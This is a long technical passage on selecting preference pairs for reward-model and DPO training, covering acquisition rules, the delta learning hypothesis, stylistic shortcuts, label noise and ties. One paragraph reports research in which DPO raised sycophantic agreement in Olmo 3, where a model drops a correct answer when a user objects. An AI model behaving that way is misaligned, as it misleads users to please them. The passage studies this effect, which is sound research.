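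Shen and colleagues conclude that good comparisons should cover a wide range of features and have "moderate reward differences". They liken a pair with a large reward difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which provides little information about either player's ability.

They tested eight acquisition rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, with responses from three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A fixed reward model acted as the oracle. In each round, they used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, then retrained a small reward model on all the labels so far. They measured how closely the small model's ranking of 500 responses to each test prompt matched the oracle's, and how highly the oracle scored the small model's top choice.

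D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account performed best and varied least between runs. They beat the rule that chose the smallest margins, the rule that chose the largest, and a rule that maximized the determinant using z zᵀ alone. That last rule differs from D-optimal design only in leaving out p(1 − p), so its worse performance is fairly direct evidence that favouring unpredictable labels helps once the responses are varied enough. The evidence that moderate margins themselves help is weaker, because none of the eight rules selected pairs simply for having a moderate margin.

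The low-margin rule improved most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons across prompts, where the annotator judges which of two responses better suits its own prompt. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that equally good responses to the same prompt are often similar, while equally good responses to different prompts can have almost nothing in common, so the low-margin rule may have had more informative ties to choose from.

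### Settling the order of every pair

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* makes a more precise case for near-ties. Its goal is to predict, with high probability, which response wins in every pair of a collection. The method keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward in each pair. An interval from 1 to 5 settles the winner because it lies entirely above zero, while a much narrower interval from −0.2 to 0.6 does not, because it includes zero. D-optimal design does not use this distinction, because its objective is to reduce uncertainty about the weights whether or not the order of a pair is settled.

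The paper proposes a simple greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated difference in reward|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The interval from 1 to 5 scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the one from −0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the rule chooses the second pair. Uncertainty sampling uses only the estimated difference. The added width gives low priority to near-copies, because their features differ so little that the interval is narrow.

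The paper proves the greedy rule's advantage in a stylized case with d pairs, each of which depends on its own weight. All but one have a true margin of 1, and the last has a small margin ε. The number of labels needed to determine a pair's order grows as 1/margin². A rule that looks only at widths spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling each pair once its order is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width-only rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

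A second, more complicated algorithm has a guarantee that holds for any collection of pairs. The paper compares this guarantee with a lower bound on the number of labels any method would need, and the gap between them depends on the largest true margin. If no margin exceeds 4, the main term of the guarantee is at most about seven times the corresponding lower bound, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

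These results depend on treating every pair as equally important. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to a single pair whose responses differ in reward by 0.1. Misordering A and B would lose a developer 0.2 in reward, while misordering A and D would lose 4.0. An exact tie would use up labels forever, so the theory assumes there are none. The paper defends the goal on the grounds that a reward model should rank all responses, not just find the best one, but it leaves open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

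The researchers tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding 50 labels at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out preferences most accurately when the greedy rule chose the pairs. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the same accuracy, while D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. The slow start makes sense if a model with few labels cannot yet tell which pairs are ties.

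They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the choices. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives on average, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. This fits reasonably well with the results of Shen and colleagues, who did not test a similar rule.

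Uncertainty sampling did far worse on an artificial collection of 100 pairs. Sixty had large margins, and their features differed in many directions. The other 40 had small margins and small feature differences, nearly all along one shared direction. By the Fisher formula, a label for one of these 40 pairs carries about a fortieth as much information as a label for one of the other 60, but uncertainty sampling still concentrated on them. After as many as 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than the other rules had, because its labels carried so little information about the remaining directions. The test shows that this failure can happen, but because the researchers designed the collection to have this structure, the result can't be used to estimate how often the failure would happen with real responses.

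## High-margin pairs and the strength of the training signal

Two arguments favour high-margin pairs, and people often confuse them. The first is that a policy learns most when it confidently predicts the wrong winner, so annotators should label the pairs with the largest implicit margin, where the policy is most confident. The second is that a large true margin, meaning a large difference in quality, shows the policy a clear direction of improvement. Developers can only estimate the true margin from a reward model's scores. In the earlier example, A and D had the largest explicit margin but the smallest implicit margin, so only the second argument supports labelling them.

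### The weight in the DPO gradient

The first argument is about how far training moves the policy on a single pair. Write m for the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model never changes, so only the policy's log probabilities contribute to the gradient of m, and the chain rule gives

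gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−m) · (∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)).

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m), the logistic function of the rejected reward minus the chosen reward, weights each pair. It equals the probability, implied by the policy's rewards, that the rejected response would be preferred. The weight is 0.12 if the policy favours the chosen response by 2, 0.5 at a tie and 0.88 if it favours the rejected response by 2.

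Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate. The weight also reduces a pair's influence on training once the policy has learned it. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) treats this as a reason to prefer smaller gaps in quality, since a pair with a learned margin of 4 has a weight of only 0.018.

A developer who is choosing pairs doesn't know the label yet and can only consider the expected weight. Suppose the policy predicts that the first response wins with probability p, while annotators actually prefer it at a rate q. The weight is 1 − p if the first response wins and p if it loses, so

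expected weight = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = ½ − ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

When the policy predicts a tie, p is 0.5 and the expected weight is 0.5 for any q. For any other prediction, the expected weight exceeds 0.5 only if p and q are on opposite sides of 0.5, meaning the policy is wrong more often than right.

The expected weight does not include the direction of the update. When annotators disagree, some labels push the policy toward the first response and others toward the second. If we count the first direction as positive and the second as negative, the average weight is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

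| Actual rate q | Expected weight if p = 50% | Expected weight if p = 95% | Average push if p = 50% | Average push if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 63% | 0.50 | 0.38 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.77 | −0.30 | −0.75 |

Correcting a confident mistake does move the policy further than settling a tie, so the first argument is right on this point. The average push can approach 1 for a confident mistake, but for a tie it is at most 0.5, and zero if annotators split evenly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a similar result for single responses: DPO makes a response more likely if it wins more often than the policy predicts, and less likely if it wins less often.

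But an acquisition rule can't separate confident mistakes from confident correct predictions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the policy agreed with the oracle on 63 per cent of the pairs with the largest implicit margin for their prompt. If the policy had predicted the winner of every such pair with 95 per cent confidence, the expected weight would have been 0.38, below the 0.5 for a tie. A policy that is badly overconfident but right more often than not therefore does not meet the condition.

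The argument can still work only if high-margin pairs have a larger difference between the two log-probability gradients, the last factor in the formula. At an expected weight of 0.38, a high-margin pair would need a difference about 1.3 times that of a tie to produce an equally large update. If the policy's 95 per cent predictions were accurate, the pair would need a difference more than five times as large. Some increase is plausible, because near-copies, whose similar gradients mostly cancel, are unlikely to have a large implicit margin. But a large difference may also come from a long response. The rule of Muldrew and colleagues favours large implicit margins without measuring the gradient difference.

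None of this helps with the first round of labels, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, however large its difference in quality.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The second argument applies even if the policy is already right about the pair. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even if neither response is better than the model's own. Training the model to imitate the chosen response would then be useless or harmful, but training it to prefer that response to a worse one can still help.

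The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, reduced this to 4.4 when the responses had three headings each. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs to write more headings, but not when to stop. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged.

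The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response from a model about as good as the 3-billion-parameter Llama or better. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Imitating the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Their largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. The original Tülu 3 recipe uses responses from a range of models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models and always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training on these pairs raised the model's average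 over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original preference data raised it to 63.0.

This is good evidence that a contrast can be useful, but it also casts doubt on whether such pairs need annotation. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. Using GPT-4o therefore did not improve the overall score, although its labels changed the results on individual benchmarks. If developers can predict the winner well enough, they could keep the high-margin pairs for training and spend the labelling budget elsewhere.

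Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen models in every combination, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average rating gap within pairs grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models made the trained model worse. In both cases, training reduced the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own.

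They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student and two teachers are each represented by a list of weights, and accuracy depends only on the angle between these weights and the ideal ones. Let α₀, α₁ and α₂ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. This helps if

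(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s,

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is 0.072, so the student improves if s is below 0.09, even though it is better than both teachers. With many weights, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and s is close to zero. Real language models often train on similar text, however, so their errors may well be related.

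### Released models trained on wide gaps

Two openly documented model families have used the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model family of the same name, describes its use for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. For 200,000 prompts, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. These two models averaged 83.2 and 35.1 on the developers' benchmarks.

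In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development version, imitating the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The chosen responses came from a stronger model this time, but the developers suspect they were still worse than the examples the model had already imitated. The gain also persisted after later reinforcement learning. In a single run, the model scored 74.1 with DPO as an intermediate step and 71.9 without it.

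Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without the long reasoning, uses preference data that combines 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen sizes, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 conversations with several turns (Blank, Ying and colleagues, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). The slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice* explain that the developers deliberately put weak models in the judged pool and used the worst response as the rejected one. The slides add that SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters (Hugging Face, *SmolLM3*, 2025), ended up with a similar setup.

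In these recipes, the gap is between the models that wrote the responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates this generator-level gap from the sample-level gap between two responses. Only the sample-level gap corresponds to a margin that an acquisition rule could use, since a larger model can still give the worse response to a given prompt. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels that prefer the larger model's response against correct answers, using the 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in which exactly one response matched the answer. The labels were right for 85 to 89 per cent of these pairs on search tasks, but for only about 66 per cent on reasoning tasks. In one case, training on pairs from a search-trained 7-billion-parameter model and its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered a stronger student's score.

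### Length, style and other unwanted differences

A wide gap may be a gap in something other than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily a policy could exploit this when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If a stylistic feature appears in a fraction a of the chosen responses and a fraction b of the rejected ones, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

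½ + ½|a − b|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 20 per cent, counting bullet points gives the right label 80 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce the problem.

Measurements on real pairs suggest that such shortcuts are common. The chosen response was longer in 82 per cent of the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55 per cent in a dataset with many generators and an AI judge. Two pairings of OLMo 2 models showed no length bias, but in one of them, a classifier that saw only formatting features still separated chosen from rejected answers to maths problems with an AUROC of 83 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

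Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Training on the judged dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The policies also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the judged data, which Curci and colleagues interpret as a sign of shortcuts. This evidence is ambiguous because a real difference in quality would also make the pairs easier to rank. Curci and colleagues did not test whether altering the stylistic features restored performance.

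Their result conflicts with that of Geng and colleagues, who found that small-model pairs matched the judged data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. The two experiments used different generators, student sizes and benchmarks, and neither shows which difference explains the disagreement.

Unwanted differences can also be invisible in individual pairs. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, where a model gives a correct answer but abandons it when the user objects. The rate in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO. Training only on the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs produced a rate of 35 per cent, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6 per cent. The preference data contained no explicit examples of the behaviour, and only 4 per cent of it was multi-turn conversations. But Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as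 Qwen3 0.6B, and the policy apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality.

One way to keep a stylistic habit from identifying the chosen response is to use more generators. Curci and colleagues tried this with nine models and no judge. The average gain for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model grew from 0.8 to 2.0 points, and two of the other three models also improved, though the results stayed well below those of judged data. Another way is to build each pair by revising a response, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Revision can leave most irrelevant features unchanged, so the pair has a clear contrast without needing a large margin.

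Selecting pairs from the policy's own samples avoids part of the problem, since the same model wrote both responses. But if the reward model favours long answers, the pairs with the largest explicit margins will still tend to contain one long answer and one short one.

Even the role of correctness is unclear. *Decomposing the Delta* trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on maths answers from a 4-billion-parameter one. The score rose from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent for all four combinations of right and wrong answers, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Most of what the model learned from these pairs was therefore not which final answers are correct.

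### Rejected responses the policy would never write

A very bad response may be so unlikely under the policy that discouraging it barely changes what the policy writes. DPO's implied reward doesn't reflect this, because it depends on probability ratios. Halving a response's probability lowers its implied reward by β log 2 whether that probability starts at 20 per cent or one in a million, but the policy's output changes noticeably only in the first case.

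Pan and colleagues make a related point by deriving the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (P(y is chosen) / P(y is rejected))^(1/β),

where the two probabilities describe how often y appears as a chosen or a rejected response in the data. Two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar policies if they differ only in answers that almost never appear among the chosen ones. Making a bad answer even worse may therefore have little effect.

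The loss also constrains only the relative likelihood of the two responses. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) warn in *SLIME* that a policy can widen the margin while making the preferred response less likely too. For example, the loss falls if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely.

Pan and colleagues tested whether rejected responses from the policy itself would help. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10 per cent of the data with such pairs raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent. When the chosen responses were poor, the rate rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain.

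The Olmo 3 results are evidence against the strong form of the objection. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected responses for Olmo 3 Think, and the policy still improved. Language models use the same parameters for every response, so discouraging one poor argument can make similar ones less likely. The model in the heading experiment generalized in the same way, learning to write far more headings than any of its training examples had. The objection is weaker anyway for a developer who selects from the policy's own samples, because the policy has just written the bad response.

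### The quality of the chosen response

Pairing the best response with the worst widens the gap between them and also guarantees a good chosen response. Pan and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers, and trained the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model that Geng and colleagues had used. The next table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates after DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7 per cent.

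| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. In a further test, Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses. Increasing the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and increasing it from 1.3 to 4.5 on another set raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points.

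The gap between the chosen and rejected responses still made some difference. On these UltraFeedback prompts, training on pairs of the best and worst responses gave better results on all five benchmarks than training on pairs of the best and high-tier responses. The quality of the chosen response had a much larger effect on AlpacaEval 2 than on the tests of knowledge and mathematics, where most configurations were within a few points of each other. This may simply be because the reward model that defined the tiers and the AlpacaEval judge give high scores to some of the same traits.

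Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that improving the chosen responses brought little further benefit once those responses were about as good as the student's own. They averaged results over 11 benchmarks, only one of which was AlpacaEval 2, so the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement.

The source of the rejected responses probably also explains some of this. Pan and colleagues show that if the policy keeps generating the rejected responses during training and β is small, DPO becomes nearly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The gradient of the log probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so the rejected term drops out, leaving only the chosen term. In their UltraFeedback test, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, a much weaker model wrote the rejected responses,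 so the rejected term did not drop out, and DPO helped even though fine-tuning on the chosen responses hurt.

A low-margin rule does not control the quality of the chosen response. In the earlier example it selects A and B, which are both good, but if the four scores had been 3.0, 1.0, −0.9 and −1.0, it would have selected the two worst. A pair does not need the widest gap to avoid this problem. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

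## Label noise and hard pairs

A low-margin rule sends annotators the pairs on which they are most likely to pick the worse response. How much this matters depends on how quickly the error rate falls as the true margin grows, and on whether annotators also make errors that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't predict.

Call a label wrong if it prefers the response with the lower true reward. At a true margin of m, the Bradley-Terry model makes a label wrong with probability

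e = σ(−m),

and two independent labels for the same pair agree with probability (1 − e)² + e².

| True margin | Wrong labels | Two labels agree | Average reward lost by trusting one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | 0.14 |

The last column multiplies the error rate by the margin. Errors at a tie are frequent but harmless, because the two responses are equally good. By this measure, errors do the most harm at a margin of about 1.3.

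The factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information given earlier already accounts for all these errors, so a 50 per cent error rate at ties is not a reason to avoid labelling them. Label noise is a reason to avoid close pairs only if annotators make more mistakes on them than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, or if the training method performs poorly with noisy labels.

### How often people agree

Researchers sort real pairs by annotators' stated strength of preference because the true margins are unknown. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), asking annotators to choose one of four strengths for each label. The table shows how often Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models predicted the preferred response on their own test sets.

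| Stated strength | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These figures include the reward models' mistakes as well as the annotators'. The safety model predicted only 64.6 per cent of the "significantly better" helpfulness labels, while the helpfulness model predicted 80.7 per cent of the same labels. Meta says people also agree with each other more often on distinct pairs, but gives no numbers.

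*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to measuring human error because it includes repeat judgments by the same people. Participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better (74 per cent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59 per cent). Not every change was a reversal, since participants could also answer "about the same". With so few judgments, the 15-point difference could be due to chance, but it led the researchers to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

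In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) found far higher agreement in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They held out one annotator at a time and checked whether that person agreed with the others. The held-out annotator agreed 96 per cent of the time when the others had expressed a weak preference, and 100 per cent of the time otherwise. But they counted only cases in which the others were unanimous. The published counts are consistent with three annotators per pair and a two-to-one split on only about 5 per cent of pairs.

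*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of its 10,000 pairs. The large gap between this rate and HelpSteer3's probably reflects how the datasets were built. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers HelpSteer3's predecessor, describes an effort to avoid tasks where the preference couldn't be estimated confidently from annotators' answers. Similar filtering may have removed many contested pairs from HelpSteer3.

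Two annotators can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. Both labels can then be accurate, and asking the annotators to read more carefully won't make them agree.

### Which errors hurt which pairs

Many simulations use a deterministic oracle, such as Yang and colleagues' fixed reward model, which always picks the response with the higher score, however small the difference. Because the oracle makes no random errors, even near-ties are very informative. Suppose the only unknown is how many units of clarity are worth one unit of accuracy, and the answer lies between 0 and 4. Comparing two responses that would tie if the answer were 2 rules out half the range, and ten comparisons that each halve the remaining range narrow it to a width of about 0.004. By then, human annotators would be choosing almost at random. With noisy labels, halving the uncertainty takes about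 four times as many labels.

A deterministic oracle may also decide near-ties by a slight bias, such as one toward bullet points. A policy that learns this bias will score higher if the same oracle evaluates it, so such simulations may overstate the benefit of low-margin selection.

Uniform errors have a different effect. Suppose annotators reverse a fraction ε of their labels regardless of the pair, for instance by clicking the wrong button. An annotator who ignores the text and clicks at random on 20 per cent of pairs has the same effect as ε = 10 per cent. If the first response would otherwise win with probability p, it now wins with probability

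q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The Fisher information that a two-way label provides about the difference in reward, u, is (dq/du)² / (q(1 − q)). The derivative of p with respect to u is p(1 − p), so dq/du = (1 − 2ε) p(1 − p) and

information = (1 − 2ε)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

Without errors this reduces to p(1 − p). Dividing the two gives the share of information that survives:

share = (1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

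With ε = 10 per cent, a label on a tied pair keeps 0.8² = 0.64 of its information, a loss of 36 per cent. With the same ε and p = 0.95, q is 0.86 and the label keeps 0.64 × 0.0475 / 0.1204, or about 0.25, a loss of about 75 per cent.

Label noise costs high-margin pairs a larger share of their information than low-margin pairs, because most of the information in a high-margin pair comes from the rare labels that go against the expected winner. If a response expected to win 98 per cent of the time loses, that is normally strong evidence that the margin is smaller than expected. But if one label in ten is a mistake, the unexpected result is probably a mistake too.

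Annotators who guess on close pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose they choose at random on half of the pairs with a true margin below 1 and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. When the true margin is zero, this is equivalent to an error rate of 25 per cent, so a label provides only a quarter of the information it would without guessing. Labels on pairs with margins of 1 or more lose no information. The table compares the information from one label under each assumption.

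| True margin | Bradley-Terry only | 10% uniform errors | Guessing on half of close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Uniform errors therefore strengthen the case for smaller margins, at least for a developer who wants information about the reward. The most informative margin for estimating the size of a single coefficient falls from 2.4 to about 1.8. In the four-response example, the pair A and D goes from being 28 times as informative as A and B by this measure to five times as informative. A reward model that doesn't allow for the errors would learn a margin of about 2.0 for A and D instead of 4.0.

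A developer who only needs the labels to identify the better response may still prefer the pair A and D. With 10 per cent uniform errors, the label for that pair is wrong 11 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for A and B.

The main threat to low-margin selection is that annotators guess on close pairs, and there is some evidence that they do. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to pick a winner, and they favoured the second response, especially when they rated one response only slightly better. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that position has no effect, so this bias probably means that some of the choices were guesses.

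A uniform error rate of 10 per cent looks less likely, at least in Meta's safety data. Meta's reward model predicted 94.3 per cent of the "significantly better" labels, but no model could be expected to predict more than 90 per cent if annotators had reversed one label in ten at random.

### What the remedies cost

Collecting several labels for each pair and using the majority reduces label noise, but it removes a smaller share of the errors on the pairs that a low-margin rule selects. If a single label is wrong with probability e, the majority of three independent labels is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. This lowers the error rate from 12 to 4 per cent at a true margin of 2 and from 27 to 18 per cent at a margin of 1, but leaves it at 50 per cent at a tie. Collecting three labels also triples the cost of annotation.

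The additional labels would usually give a reward model more information if the developer used them on new pairs. In D-optimal design, one label for a tie whose reward difference has a variance of 1 multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1.25. Three labels for that tie multiply it by 1.75, while one label for each of three unrelated ties multiplies it by 1.95. Combining the three labels by majority vote loses some of the 1.75, because a two-to-one split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous decision.

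Keeping only pairs with unanimous labels is even more expensive. Three annotators agree on a quarter of exact ties, so the developer pays for 12 labels to keep one pair, and that pair's label is still arbitrary. At a margin of 3, the developer pays for about 3.5 labels per pair kept. Repeated labels are more useful for finding careless annotators or for cancelling a position bias by showing the responses in the opposite order.

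Another remedy is to let annotators declare a tie. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. If u is the reward of A minus that of B, then

P(A) = σ(u − δ) and P(B) = σ(−u − δ),

and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". In their simulations they set δ = 1. At an exact tie, the simulated person then answers "About Equal" 46 per cent of the time. At a margin of 2, the person does so 22 per cent of the time and picks the worse response only 5 per cent of the time, down from 12 per cent without the option.

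A declared tie is also informative. Allowing ties as a third answer raises the Fisher information from 0.250 to 0.288 at a margin of 0 and from 0.105 to 0.199 at a margin of 2. Developers only get this benefit if they know δ and use a training loss that supports ties, which the standard DPO loss doesn't.

Researchers often discard ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgments and excluded the 18 per cent that were "about the same" when training its reward model. In the simulated example, a low-margin rule could lose almost half its labels this way. Discarding ties also exaggerates the preferences in the remaining labels. At a true margin of 2, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would learn a margin of about 2.7.

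Annotators also vary widely in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7 per cent, and annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A tie can therefore mean that the responses are equally good or that the annotator didn't compare them carefully.

The acquisition rule can also account for the annotator's doubt before anyone labels the pair. The mutual information that Bıyık and colleagues use does this, which gives some protection against guessing. In the earlier ensemble example, the label for the pair with predictions of 60 and 40 per cent was worth 0.03 bits. If annotators guess half the time on pairs this close, its value falls to 0.007 bits. The label for the pair with predictions of 90 and 10 per cent is still worth 0.53 bits, because the annotator has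 a clear preference whichever prediction is right.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the information, which could reflect the time a person needs to answer, and prove that the robot should stop asking when no remaining question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty. A developer could give close calls a larger penalty if they take longer to judge. In the user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot. Each person saw 15 questions chosen by mutual information and 15 chosen by volume removal. The volume removal questions included several pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

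The method requires a good model of human choice, a limitation that Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. For language models, it also requires an ensemble whose disagreements are meaningful, which takes more training and computation.

### Noise or difficulty

Even with perfect labels, some pairs might be too hard for a model to learn from. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that such pairs make DPO worse and that developers should leave them out.

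The paper defines difficulty as the DPO loss on pairs the model hasn't trained on. It splits a labelled dataset in half, trains a policy on each half and uses it to score the other half, then repeats this with two more splits and averages the losses. The loss falls as the implicit margin m, the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, rises. A near-tie, where m is close to zero, has a loss of about 0.69. The hardest pairs by this definition are those where the policy most strongly favours the rejected response, so m is large and negative.

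This ranking is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues also recorded the training step after which a policy reliably favoured the chosen response, for 300 test pairs and 40 training runs. Policies learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, and the average step had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the average loss.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. All four did better when training left out the hardest 40 per cent of a small, carefully curated dataset, and the hardest 50 per cent of UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, their method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The baseline figures come from another paper's DPO runs, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. The comparison across the four models is better controlled, because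 every version of a model used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO.

To test whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they concluded that noise was not the main cause. But reversing every label only helps if most of them are wrong. If 30 per cent are wrong, reversal makes 70 per cent wrong, and if the labels are random, about half are still wrong after reversal. They also used a reward model to correct the labels, which raised the DPO win rates by less than a point. This is better evidence that noise was not the main cause, though it depends on how well the reward model detects wrong labels.

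Their main evidence for difficulty comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. Starting from the easiest pairs, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. If a fixed set of wrong labels caused all the harm, one might expect the same cutoff for every model. But a larger model may also rank pairs more accurately, which would push the wrong labels closer to the hard end of the ranking and raise the best cutoff.

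The examples they print suggest that both noise and difficulty contribute. Around the 60th percentile, the labels are correct but the tasks involve long additions or translation from Japanese to Filipino. At the end of the ranking, they judge two of three examples to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the label marks a rambling answer as better than one that simply adds the punctuation.

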